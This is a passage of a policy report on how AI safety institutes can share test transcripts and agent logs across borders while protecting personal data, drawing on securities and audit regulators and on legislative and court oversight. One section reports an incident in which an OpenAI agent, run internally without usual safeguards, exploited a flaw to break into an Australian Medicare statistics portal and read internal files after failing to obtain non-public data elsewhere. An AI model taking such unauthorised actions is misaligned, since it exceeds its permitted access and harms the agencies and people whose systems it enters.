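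People mentioned in other users' conversations may get much less protection. Suppose each user contributes one conversation, and 20 tenants have asked the chatbot about the same landlord. The noise hides any one tenant well, but removing all the data about the landlord could change the count by 20. For him the effective ε is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee means almost nothing. Noise in the published count also doesn't protect the conversations on the institute's server.

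Differential privacy is best for large-scale, regular statistics, such as how often a widely used chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It is unsuitable for investigating a single incident, because it would hide the event investigators want to see.

### The Medicare incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

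OpenAI recorded the incident in August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email described a flaw that let the agent send instructions to the server through the public reporting page. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

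OpenAI's account of the patient records has some support. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. But a settings file can contain an administrator's name or a password, and these accounts do not list the files the agent opened. In September, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigations were continuing and would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

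The agent's contact with other websites was also unclear at first. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* named three more bodies that might have been affected, including the Victorian Department of Health. Officials cited by BOL News described the agent's activity on three other government websites as authorised access to public information. That description does not rule out a failed attempt to get non-public data. The complete log would show exactly what the agent tried.

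### One request, three forms of access

The rest of this example is hypothetical. OpenAI has given CAISSI the complete log, and the Australian institute asks CAISSI for it. The institute wants to know how the agent got in, whether the agent read anything about identifiable people, and what it tried on other websites. The log has 600 steps. It includes a settings file that names two Services Australia administrators, and other passages contain OpenAI's confidential instructions to the agent.

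OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, so the Australian institute might be able to get what it needs from its own government. A request to CAISSI makes more sense if that evidence is incomplete or the institute wants an independent check.

To send a **redacted log**, CAISSI replaces the administrators' names with labels and removes OpenAI's instructions. It would probably still need OpenAI's consent, because the agent's commands could reveal other trade secrets. The Australians can follow the break-in step by step and see which websites the agent visited, but they have to take CAISSI's word that the removed passages contain no patient data.

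They can check part of this in their own country. Services Australia's server may have recorded the requests it received on 19 June, and each of them should match a step in the log. A request with no matching step would suggest that someone had removed part of the log. A perfect match would be weaker evidence that the log is complete, since the server's records may be incomplete too. The log also explains how to exploit the flaw, so CAISSI should confirm that Services Australia has fixed the portal before sending the log, and should send it securely.

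In an inspection, two Australian specialists travel to CAISSI and read the full log on a computer with no internet connection. They can confirm that the settings file names two administrators and no patients. In their notes they write "two staff names" instead of the names, and CAISSI checks the notes before they leave. OpenAI's consent is essential because the inspectors will see its confidential instructions. The visit costs more than an email, but the expense is reasonable after a break-in at a government health website.

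**A sealed environment** lets the Australians check the log without seeing it. CAISSI loads the log into an enclave, and the Australians load a program that looks for Medicare numbers, which have a fixed format and a check digit. They also add a list of file names from the server and keep it hidden from CAISSI. The program reports how many Medicare numbers it found and which of the listed files the agent opened.

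This works well for a narrow question. A result of zero is reassuring about Medicare numbers in their usual form, but the program would miss a patient described in words or a number stored in code. It also could not show how the agent got in unless both sides approved an output that revealed much more. Adding noise would defeat the purpose, because the Australians need to distinguish zero from one and the noise could shift the count by as much as 6.

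The best place to start is the redacted log, which is enough to answer most of the questions and exposes the fewest people. If the Australian institute still has doubts about the redacted passages, it should ask to inspect only those passages at CAISSI. An enclave would be worth the preparation if the two institutes expected to search thousands of logs for Medicare numbers.

The form of access would matter even more if the log contained patients' records. Australian law puts special limits on disclosing Medicare information, so a full copy from CAISSI might give the institute records that Services Australia could not lawfully give it. In that case, the reviewer should refuse a full copy and ask CAISSI to confirm only that the log contains the records, so that Services Australia can deal with them.

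## Writing the safeguards into the agreement

After a transcript or log goes to a partner abroad, its protection depends on the partner's law and on what the partner has promised. Financial regulators have long drafted such promises. Securities regulators send one another personal data when they investigate fraud across borders, and the American audit regulator reads accounting firms' files in other countries.

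### What securities regulators promise

A French regulator investigating insider trading might need to send a trader's bank records to a regulator in Asia. In 2019 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide association, drafted an arrangement for such transfers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *EDPS Decision concerning the use of the IOSCO-ESMA Administrative Arrangement* (2019) includes the text as an annex. The EDPS thought ESMA's transfers might be too frequent and too large for the exceptions for occasional transfers.

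The arrangement is not legally binding and supplements the regulators' existing memoranda, so the regulators could add protection for personal data without renegotiating dozens of agreements. Members of the International Network could do the same by adopting one data-protection arrangement for all of them.

Under the arrangement, a regulator sends only the personal data the recipient needs for its regulatory work, and the recipient does not use the data for an incompatible purpose. People can ask a regulator whether it has sent their data abroad, see the data and have mistakes corrected. The regulators can restrict these rights to protect an investigation, but only if the law provides for the restriction and only while the reason lasts.

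Someone who believes that a regulator has broken these promises can seek redress from a court or another competent body in the country where the breach occurred. The arrangement itself gives her no enforceable rights, so any remedy depends on that country's law. The regulators also undertake to settle her complaint or, if they cannot, to take part in non-binding mediation. If the sender concludes that the recipient has broken the safeguards, it stops sending data until the recipient has fixed the breach.

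The rules on sharing data further are stricter for recipients abroad than for those at home. A regulator that receives data needs the sender's written consent, and suitable assurances from the new recipient, before sending the data to another country that the EU has not recognised as adequate. Within its own country, it can share the data without consent to bring enforcement proceedings or assist a criminal prosecution, if this is consistent with the purpose of the original transfer. It can also disclose data when the law requires, but it must tell the sender first and try to limit the disclosure.

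The *EU Administrative Arrangement Notice* (2021) from the Alberta Securities Commission in Canada warns the public that their data may go to law enforcement bodies, including where this would help another body fulfil its mandate. That is reasonable for a securities regulator, which often collects evidence for prosecutions. An AI safety institute tests models and has no such purpose, so it should not copy this exception for law enforcement.

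Each regulator reviews its own procedures and reports the results to an assessment group, a subcommittee of the participating regulators. A regulator can also ask another to check whether it is applying the safeguards. If a regulator fails to correct serious faults, the group can recommend its removal, and the regulator can appeal. Because the reviewers are colleagues who need one another's help with investigations, they may hesitate to expel anyone.

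European data-protection authorities provide an outside check. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 4/2019 on the draft Administrative Arrangement* (2019) found the safeguards appropriate, but only if the signatories complied with every clause. The Board expected national authorities to monitor the arrangement in practice and to suspend transfers if the protection failed. The EDPS also required ESMA to report every year on the number of transfers, the requests and complaints it had received, the disputes it could not resolve and any disclosures that recipients were legally required to make. These figures could reveal a problem that nobody had complained about. For example, if a regulator made thousands of transfers and received no requests for years, people probably did not know they could make one.

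The opinion and the decision were both issued before the regulators began using the arrangement, so they are evidence of careful design but not of good results.

### American audit inspections abroad

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever the firms are based. Its inspectors read the work papers, in which a firm records what it checked and whom it asked. These papers can contain personal details about a company's staff and customers.

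In Europe, the PCAOB has generally signed two agreements with the national audit regulator, one on cooperation and one on data protection. Keeping them separate allows a privacy authority to examine the data-protection terms without reopening the terms of inspection.

Getting access in China was much harder. In 2021 the PCAOB found that the Chinese authorities would give access only under a cooperative agreement, but took positions that kept such agreements from being completed or fully carried out. By then Congress had passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 companies based in China faced a possible trading ban.

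In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, by the law firm Miller Canfield, describes it as the most detailed arrangement the PCAOB had made with a foreign jurisdiction. According to Gensler (2022), in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations*, China agreed to let American inspectors choose any audit, interview anyone at the firm who had worked on it, pass information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (which Gensler chaired) and read complete, unredacted work papers. Inspectors would use "view only" procedures for a few kinds of information, such as personal details, as they had in some other countries. They could therefore check the original record without taking those details away.

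The PCAOB tested the promises that autumn. According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022), it sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They chose eight audits to examine from the types that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB asked for one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The inspectors found numerous potential deficiencies, about as many as the PCAOB usually finds on a first visit to a country.

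Two institutes could test their agreement in the first few months by each requesting a file that the other would rather not share. They would then learn whether the agreement works before they have to rely on it in a serious dispute.

The Chinese account of the same inspections differs in emphasis. In Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), an official said that the Americans had obtained the papers through the Chinese regulator, which also took part in the interviews, and that the Chinese side had given certain data, such as personal details, "proper treatment". The PCAOB, however, reported that China had withheld and redacted nothing. Both accounts may refer to the view-only procedures, but outsiders could not check this when the protocol was signed because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out, its full text was not public.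 Institutes can avoid such doubts by publishing their rules on personal data, even if they keep the rest of an agreement confidential.

The inspections continued in 2026. In October, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Washington was then examining the agreement more closely. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted that it did not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued complete access.

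An inspector with access may still not act on what it finds. The Brattle Group counted 39 new American enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before, and attributed the fall partly to leadership changes at the regulators (*Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026).

### The European guarantees for public bodies

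The EDPB turned its requirements into a general list in *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020), which covers both binding and non-binding agreements between public bodies. The list does not apply to transfers for national security, defence or criminal law enforcement. An institute outside the EU has to deal with it only when a European partner wants to send personal data, but it is a useful checklist for anyone. An agreement should:

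- define its terms, its purposes, the categories of personal data and what the parties may do with them;
- allow a further compatible use only if the recipient first tells the sender, which may object;
- limit transfers to accurate and necessary data;
- set a maximum retention period if the law does not already set one;
- require security measures, with stronger ones for sensitive data such as health records;
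- provide for notice of a data breach, preferably by a deadline;
- make its privacy terms public and, with few exceptions, have the sender inform the people concerned individually;
- let people see, correct and delete their data, and object to its use where relevant;
- generally forbid decisions with legal effects that a computer makes alone;
- exclude onward transfer unless the sender expressly agrees, with narrow exceptions;
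- give people a way to complain, an independent body to review the complaint and, in principle, a court that can award compensation;
- require internal checks and independent supervision;
- let the sender suspend transfers, with the recipient returning or deleting what it holds;
- keep protecting data already sent after the agreement ends.

Copying the securities regulators' text might not satisfy this list, because the guidelines came after Schrems II and are stricter about redress. If a person has no effective remedy under the recipient's law, the agreement must offer an alternative whose result binds the recipient, such as arbitration. The securities regulators' mediation is not binding. This could be an obstacle for CAISSI, since American privacy law would give a Frenchwoman named in a transcript very few rights, and a federal agency might be reluctant to accept an arbitrator's decision.

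### Clauses for two institutes

Suppose the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources and its Canadian counterpart want to exchange agent transcripts every week. They did not intend their memorandum to cover the personal information involved, so they draw up a separate arrangement for it. The table lists suggested terms, which adapt the financial and European rules to AI testing. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

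| Clause | Suggested term | Failure it prevents | Sign that it is not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use each file only to check or compare the evaluation named in the request | Staff use a test file to investigate a user | Requests give only "AI safety" as the reason |
| Categories of data | List the kinds of personal data allowed, and exclude users' conversations unless both sides agree in writing | The exchange gradually expands to more sensitive files | Files contain kinds of data that are not on the list |
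| Minimisation | The sender removes details the recipient does not need and records why any remain | Strangers' details go abroad because redaction is tedious | A spot check finds names with no recorded reason |
| Originator control | The recipient passes nothing on without the sender's written consent | A third institute gets a file that the sender would have refused it | The sender hears about a new reader from someone else |
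| Police and intelligence bodies | No onward transfer to them unless a law compels it or the emergency clause applies | An agency gets messages for which it would have needed a warrant | An agency's questions contain details from a transcript |
| Retention | Delete each file after 90 days unless a reviewer extends the period for a named test | An archive builds up and attracts new uses | Files past the limit are still on the server or in backups |
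| Security | Encrypt files, name the people who may open them and log each opening | A thief or a curious colleague reads them | Staff share accounts, or the log has gaps |
| Individual rights | Either institute accepts a request, consults the other and replies within a month | Each institute tells the person to ask the other | Replies are late, or nobody ever makes a request |
| Breach notice | Tell the partner within 24 hours of discovering a breach | The sender cannot warn people in time | The sender first reads about a breach in the press |
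| Independent review | An outside reviewer checks files and logs each year and publishes a summary | The institutes excuse each other's mistakes | The institutes choose which files the reviewer sees |
| Suspension | The sender may stop at once, and the recipient returns or deletes what it holds | The sender keeps supplying a partner that breaks the rules | A reviewer reports the same fault twice and transfers continue |

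The clause on access by police and intelligence bodies is the hardest to draft, because no institute can promise to disobey a court order. The recipient can promise to tell the sender before it complies, raise any legal objections it has and hand over as little as possible. When the law forbids it to tell the sender about a particular demand, the EDPB suggests that it do so as soon as possible afterwards and regularly provide general information about the requests it receives. The EDPB also suggests an annex listing the laws that allow other agencies to obtain the data, which the recipient would update when those laws change.

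The Counter-Terrorism Act permits the British institute to disclose information to GCHQ but does not require it to. The institute could therefore agree not to volunteer a partner's transcripts, except in an emergency.

The clause also has to define the recipient carefully. If the agreement allows "CAISSI" to read a file, an intelligence analyst helping with one of its tests could read the file without anyone having passed it on. The agreement should name the office and the roles of the people who may open the file, and forbid them to use it in their other work.

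Originator control is difficult to monitor because a recipient can copy a file without the sender noticing. The sender could add an invented person with a working email address to a few transcripts. If someone wrote to that address, the sender would know that the file had leaked or that a reader had misused it. The recipient should know that some files contain such markers, or its researchers might mistake them for part of the test. A lack of emails is little evidence that the files are secure, since most people who obtain a file improperly will not write to anyone in it.

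A short retention period conflicts with the need to check results later. The simplest solution is for the sender to keep the original transcript while the recipient keeps only its scores and a note of how it reached them. If someone disputes the scores a year later, the recipient can ask to see the transcript again. The sender must have its own lawful reason for keeping the transcript that long.

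The people who most need the clause on individual rights may never use it because they don't know that an institute holds their data. A shopkeeper whose details an AI agent copied from her email, for example, has no reason to think they are in a transcript in Ottawa. The sending institute should tell her about the transfer unless an exception applies, such as when finding her would take disproportionate effort. The institutes should also explain on their websites how people can ask whether they hold their data. Staff could then search for the email address she gives them without first identifying everyone in their files.

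The reviewer should be as free as the PCAOB to read complete records, interview staff and choose what to examine. Otherwise the institutes could prepare a few exemplary files for each visit. View-only access would let the reviewer confirm that the institutes had deleted or redacted personal details, and would avoid creating another copy of those details.

Suspension is the only clause a sender can enforce alone, even if the agreement is not binding. The Australia–Canada memorandum requires six months' notice to leave, so a separate right to stop sending personal data immediately is worth having. Suspension protects only future files. For files already sent, the sender needs written confirmation of deletion and, if it has doubts, an inspection of the recipient's server and backups.

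### Urgent warnings

The main objection to these clauses is that they could delay an urgent warning. Suppose the Canadian institute discovers on a Saturday night that an agent has taken over an engineer's account at an Australian power company. An official who has to redact the log, check the list of permitted data and find a reviewer might lose hours. Even if the agreement included an exception for emergencies, a nervous official might wait until Monday for a lawyer to confirm that it applied.

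A short emergency clause would meet most of this objection. It could let a duty officer send personal details if serious harm is imminent and the recipient needs those details to prevent it. The officer would send only the details needed, and only to the body best placed to act, which might be the police. She would record her reasons the next working day, and the independent reviewer would examine them within a week. The recipient would delete the details once the emergency was over, unless the law required it to keep them. Officials should practise using the clause so that they don't first have to interpret it during an emergency.

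The EDPB accepts that an agreement may exceptionally let the recipient share data onward without the sender's authorisation when this is needed to protect someone's vital interests. It still expects the recipient to notify the sender first in most cases, which could be done by telephone in an emergency. Such a clause cannot replace the legal gateway that each country requires, so the drafters must check that domestic law permits the same disclosure.

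Many warnings need no personal data. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI could describe the flaw in the government website without naming a patient, so privacy rules are unlikely to be why Services Australia and the Australian institute learned of the break-in so late. An up-to-date contact list would probably save more time than weaker privacy clauses.

The greater risk is that officials get used to using the emergency clause because it is easier. The reviewer can count how often they use it and check whether the ordinary procedure would have been fast enough. If the institutes send 30 files a year under the clause and most concern disputed scores, they should stop using it for those files and find out why the ordinary procedure is too slow.

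### Where the comparison with finance fails

Securities regulators can usually demand records and punish people who break the law. The law also requires firms that audit companies listed in America to register with the PCAOB and submit to inspection. Its chair in 2022, Erica Williams, said that access to Chinese firms was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (PCAOB). An agreement between two AI safety institutes would have no comparable threat behind it. CAISSI and the British institute also depend on developers' goodwill, so a developer that disliked an inspection clause could refuse to submit its next model.

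The AI Office is more like the financial regulators, because it can demand information and impose fines. It could insist on seeing a developer's records even if the developer objected to an agreement with a partner, but it could not compel the partner to open its own records.

According to China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*, the Chinese regulator described the protocol's terms as equally binding on both sides, with each able to inspect firms in the other's country. But the threat of delisting gave only the Americans a strong means of enforcing it. AI safety institutes also have unequal bargaining power. If CAISSI suspended transfers after a breach, the British institute could lose information that it had no other way to get, whereas CAISSI might lose little from a British suspension, because most of the leading developers are American and can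 give it material directly.

Even more importantly, neither the PCAOB protocol nor the securities regulators' arrangement is a precedent for mutual audit, in which one government's institute would examine another's files and logs. The PCAOB inspects private accounting firms in Shanghai, but the protocol does not give it the right to inspect the Chinese securities regulator. Under the securities regulators' arrangement, a regulator that doubts another's safeguards can ask it to review itself and report the result.

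Audit inspectors also judge a firm's work against agreed standards. AI testing has a first best-practice document but no common rule for deciding when an evaluation is inadequate. Two institutes could start with a narrower audit of how they handle each other's files, using the clauses above as the standard. An inspector can check whether a transcript was deleted after 90 days without judging the quality of the test.

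## Answering to legislatures, courts and data-protection authorities

An independent reviewer may find that an institute kept a partner's transcript for too long, but cannot order the institute to delete it or compensate anyone. Courts and some regulators can, and a legislature can change the law that the institute relied on. But they first have to know about the exchange, and in many countries a minister can sign a memorandum of understanding without showing it to any of them.

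### Why the British Parliament misses most MoUs

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a British minister must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification by voting against the treaty, and can vote again if the minister persists. But the Act covers only agreements that are binding under international law, so a government can avoid the procedure by signing a non-binding memorandum of understanding instead. Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026) records a complaint in the House of Lords that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance.

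Ministers may have no duty, even by convention, to tell Parliament about an MoU between AI safety institutes. The convention, known as the Ponsonby rule, dates from 1924, when Arthur Ponsonby, a junior minister, promised that governments would tell Parliament about other significant international commitments as well as treaties. But a minister, Lord Grimstone, told the Lords in March 2022 that the 2010 Act had replaced the rule. His answer astonished members of the Lords committee that examines international agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 19th May 2022* (2022).

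Britain's 2022 MoU with Rwanda on relocating asylum seekers made that argument urgent. The committee concluded that the government should not have used an MoU, because nobody could legally enforce its safeguards for the asylum seekers (WiredGov, *Lords Committee expresses significant concerns about UK-Rwanda asylum arrangement*, 2022). The government replaced the MoU with a treaty in December 2023, after losing in the Supreme Court. The Lords then voted to delay ratification until the safeguards were working. The government ratified the treaty anyway, since only the Commons can block one, but both houses had been able to read and vote on it.

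The committee doesn't want to see every informal document. In Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022), a former ambassador calls such papers "the currency of daily diplomatic exchange". An MoU on testing methods resembles these routine papers. An arrangement for exchanging users' conversations is more like the Rwanda MoU, because the people affected could not enforce its safeguards.

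The committee once asked ministers to deposit significant MoUs with Parliament, warning that scrutiny would otherwise become optional (Irish Legal News' *UK*). In September 2025 it called the 2010 Act's procedure "weak and insufficient" (WiredGov's *Treaty scrutiny in Westminster* (2025)). The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy's *House of Lords International Agreements Committee inquiry on Review of treaty scrutiny* (2025) calls for scrutiny to cover non-binding instruments too. The government has resisted even a modest proposal to give Parliament more time to examine treaties, saying it needs flexibility.

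### What the State Department must send to Congress

American law goes further. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the international agreements the executive makes without Senate approval. In 2022 Congress extended the Act to some non-binding instruments, effective September 2023, before any of the agreements between AI safety institutes were made.

The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out the test. The instrument must involve a foreign government or another foreign body. In addition, either officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or the chair or leading minority-party member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee has written to the Secretary about it.

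The regulations issued under the State Department's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) list factors for judging an instrument's impact. Officials consider how important it is to relations with the other country, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States, and whether it requires a change in American law. They also consider whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation and whether Congress or the public is interested in it.

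The British–American memorandum of April 2024 could fall on either side of that line. It promises technical cooperation within existing law, which suggests a modest impact. But it also concerns American companies' unreleased products, and by 2026 the two governments were in dispute over access to them. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *International Commitments* (2026) that the agency concluding an instrument first decides whether it qualifies, and does not need the State Department's permission to conclude it. The Commerce Department would therefore have made the first judgement on its own agreement.

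It is unclear whether the State Department has ever reported an agreement on AI testing. The department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), from 30 January, lists 12 instruments, none of which is an AI testing agreement. Ten concern health programmes or the transfer of foreign nationals. Another is a joint fact sheet from talks with Australia, so even a very informal document can qualify for reporting. The Congressional Research Service mentions a reported understanding on military AI, but that has little to do with AI safety institutes.

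If the two British–American memoranda qualified, the department should have reported them by the end of May 2024 and October 2025. For the technology deals with Japan and South Korea, under which MeriTalk reported that the American institute is to work with its counterparts, the month to check is November 2025. A reader may find nothing on the department's website even if the agreements qualified. GAO found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025. It also missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time and spread the material over four web pages with no combined search.

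The Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, and this gap matters for AI testing. If the NSA made a non-binding agreement with GCHQ to exchange test results, the Act would not require anyone to report it, although the congressional intelligence committees might learn of it in other ways.

The Act also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but has no equivalent rule for non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might read this omission as deliberate. When Britain regained early access to American models in October 2026, the public accounts mentioned a summit and a change of policy but no written agreement. If the arrangement was only oral, Congress may have no text to request.

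A report to Congress also does not show that CAISSI may disclose a developer's trade secrets, or that Congress has approved the MoU. For every non-binding instrument it had published by July 2026, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power to conduct foreign affairs. That power may let CAISSI sign an MoU, but it does not let CAISSI disclose trade secrets. Congress does not have to approve the instruments it receives, and the Cato Institute (2026) makes this point about the Act in general, distinguishing transparency from consent.

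### Who approves a non-binding agreement in the EU

In the EU, another institution may have to approve an MoU before the Commission signs it. The leading case, Council v Commission (C-660/13), concerned Switzerland's contributions to poorer EU members. When Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Commission and Switzerland negotiated an addendum to extend their existing MoU to Croatia. The Commission signed the addendum without approval from the Council, which represents the member states, and the Council sued.

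The Commission relied on its treaty power to represent the EU abroad, but in July 2016 the Court of Justice held that this power did not entitle the Commission to sign. Deciding whether to sign an agreement with another country, even a non-binding one, means assessing the EU's interests in that relationship. The Court treated this as policy-making, which belongs to the Council. It annulled the decision but kept the addendum in effect until the institutions could properly replace the decision.

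The AI Office is part of the Commission, so an official drafting an MoU with CAISI should ask whether the Council has to approve it. The Commission could argue that a working arrangement between technical staff involves no policy choice of the kind in the Swiss case. That argument is plausible for a shared set of test questions, but less convincing for a promise to give an American agency findings about models on the European market. Even if the Council approved the MoU, the EDPS would still have to authorise any non-binding arrangement for transferring personal data, because the two institutions examine different questions.

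The European Parliament has no vote under this ruling. Many binding agreements require its consent, but its members would normally have to ask the Commission to find out about an MoU.

Canada and Australia also limit their main procedures to treaties. Under a 2008 policy, the Canadian government tables treaties in the House of Commons for 21 sitting days. Members can debate a treaty, but their vote does not bind the government. In Australia, ministers table treaties in both houses, usually for 15 or 20 sitting days, and a joint parliamentary committee examines each one. Neither practice covers the Australia–Canada memorandum, which is public because the Australian department published it. Australian senators can still question officials about it at their regular hearings on departmental spending.

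### What a court can review

A court cannot enforce a non-binding MoU, but it can review what officials do under one. Suppose the British institute had sent CAISSI the complete transcripts containing the shopkeeper's order book, which it should have refused to do. A British court could consider whether the decision was lawful, whether the department had the power to make it, and how the institute handled the data.

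For the first two questions, the shopkeeper would apply for judicial review. She would have to act promptly and normally within three months, which is little use if she learns of the transfer a year later. She would have years to bring a data-protection claim, which can also cover weak security or late deletion. The court could award compensation for distress even if she had lost no money.

The MoU might help the shopkeeper indirectly. If the department had promised to redact every file and sent this one unredacted, a judge could treat the promise as evidence of what reasonable care required. British courts also expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. But it is doubtful that an understanding between two governments counts as such a policy, and the shopkeeper cannot rely on the text because she has never seen it.

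A legal challenge to the MoU itself is likely to fail. In a recent American case, five non-profits challenged the arrangement under which the United States sent people to prisons in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Prevails in Legal Fight Over US-El Salvador Migrant Pact*, 2026). The non-profits had shown that the arrangement injured them, but not that a ruling in their favour would remedy the injury (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. Department of State*). Any challenge to a non-binding text has this weakness, because the text never obliged the two governments to cooperate and they can continue to do so after a court sets it aside. A claimant is more likely to succeed if she challenges a particular data transfer.

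American law may not compensate her even for an unlawful transfer. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the aviation authorities. The Social Security Administration gave his records to the Transportation Department, and a lower court found that the government had broken the Privacy Act. But in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not allow damages for emotional distress. Cooper had claimed no financial loss, so he received nothing. By contrast, the EU's General Court has compensated a man merely for losing control of his data.

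### Who can sue

The developer is in the strongest position to sue. It knows what it gave the institute, has lawyers, and may learn of a disclosure when a foreign official asks about a confidential document. In Britain it could sue for breach of contract or confidence. In the United States it could ask a court to stop a disclosure that the Trade Secrets Act forbids. But its interests may differ from those of the people named in the file. It might let the institute transfer a transcript that embarrasses a user but reveals none of the developer's secrets.

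The shopkeeper has the opposite problem, because she probably doesn't know that the transcript exists. This problem is especially hard to overcome in American courts. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending", which they could not prove because the surveillance was secret.

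The European Court of Human Rights is more generous. In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), it let a publisher challenge secret telephone surveillance without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. A person can bring such a challenge if the surveillance law might apply to her and her country offers no effective remedy. It is uncertain whether the Court would extend this to an AI safety institute, which does not conduct secret surveillance. A shopkeeper in Britain can also ask the institute directly whether it holds data about her and complain to the regulator, so she may have a remedy that Zakharov lacked.

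If she sued CAISSI, her nationality would be another obstacle, because the Privacy Act does not normally protect foreigners who live abroad. The Judicial Redress Act of 2015 lets citizens of designated countries use some of the Privacy Act's remedies, and the Attorney General has designated the EU and most of its members. But it covers only records that someone in a designated country transferred to an American authority to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It would not cover a transcript that the British institute sent to explain a difference between two scores.

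Journalists have a better chance of obtaining the agreement's text. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national-security law, sued the State Department for failing to publish agreements as the Case-Zablocki Act requires, naming at least nine. The department objected that the publisher had suffered no injury beyond not having the information. On 31 August 2026 Judge Boasberg rejected that argument and let most of the case continue (Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026)). He reasoned that when a statute entitles the public to a document, being unable to read it is enough of an injury to sue.

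The ruling is preliminary, and some American courts take a stricter view. It could help a publisher obtain an AI testing agreement that met the Act's criteria, but not a transcript, which the Act does not require anyone to publish.

### What regulators and auditors can inspect

A data-protection authority can open an investigation itself, without waiting for the shopkeeper to discover anything. In March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission, the AI Office's parent, had broken the rules on data transfers in its use of Microsoft 365, and ordered it to suspend the data flows concerned. The EDPS closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission made changes. It could order the AI Office to stop sending transcripts to Washington, but it could not make CAISI return those already there.

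The British regulator can order a compulsory audit of a government department, including the office that runs the institute. It cannot use that power on GCHQ, so a transcript passed to GCHQ could not be audited this way. Canada's Privacy Commissioner can investigate a federal institution but generally can only recommend changes. The United States has no independent data-protection authority for federal agencies. GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISSI's records, but CAISSI does not have to accept their recommendations. The State Department, for example, rejected two of GAO's seven recommendations on reporting agreements.

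Canada also has the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can review any department's national-security work, not just that of the intelligence agencies. It could therefore follow a file from the Canadian institute through a Five Eyes channel to a Canadian intelligence agency. No single British body has such a clear power to follow a file from the British institute to GCHQ.

Parliamentary committees can question ministers and officials and ask for documents, but a British minister can refuse to answer, as Narayan did when asked about models under test. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office may also change which House of Commons committee oversees it, since different committees normally oversee the Cabinet Office and the institute's former department. The new committee would have to learn the subject.

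Originator control can obstruct all this oversight. If the British regulator asks to see a transcript from CAISSI, an official may reply that CAISSI has forbidden her to show it to third parties. A promise in an MoU does not override a regulator's statutory powers, but the official may fear that CAISSI will stop sending files if she hands the transcript over. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its 2020 ruling on foreign intelligence that promises to partners must not obstruct independent oversight. The drafters can prevent the dispute by stating in the agreement that courts, regulators and auditors with legal authority over the recipient are not third parties.

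National-security exemptions are harder to draft around because they come from statute. In Britain, an exemption can free particular data from both a data-protection rule and the regulator's power to audit compliance with it. In some cases, a judge there may also hear secret evidence without the claimant present. The US government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, which sometimes ends the case. The best protection is for officials to claim these exemptions file by file and record their reasons, so that a reviewer with security clearance can later check whether each file needed one.

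### Requesting the British–American memorandum

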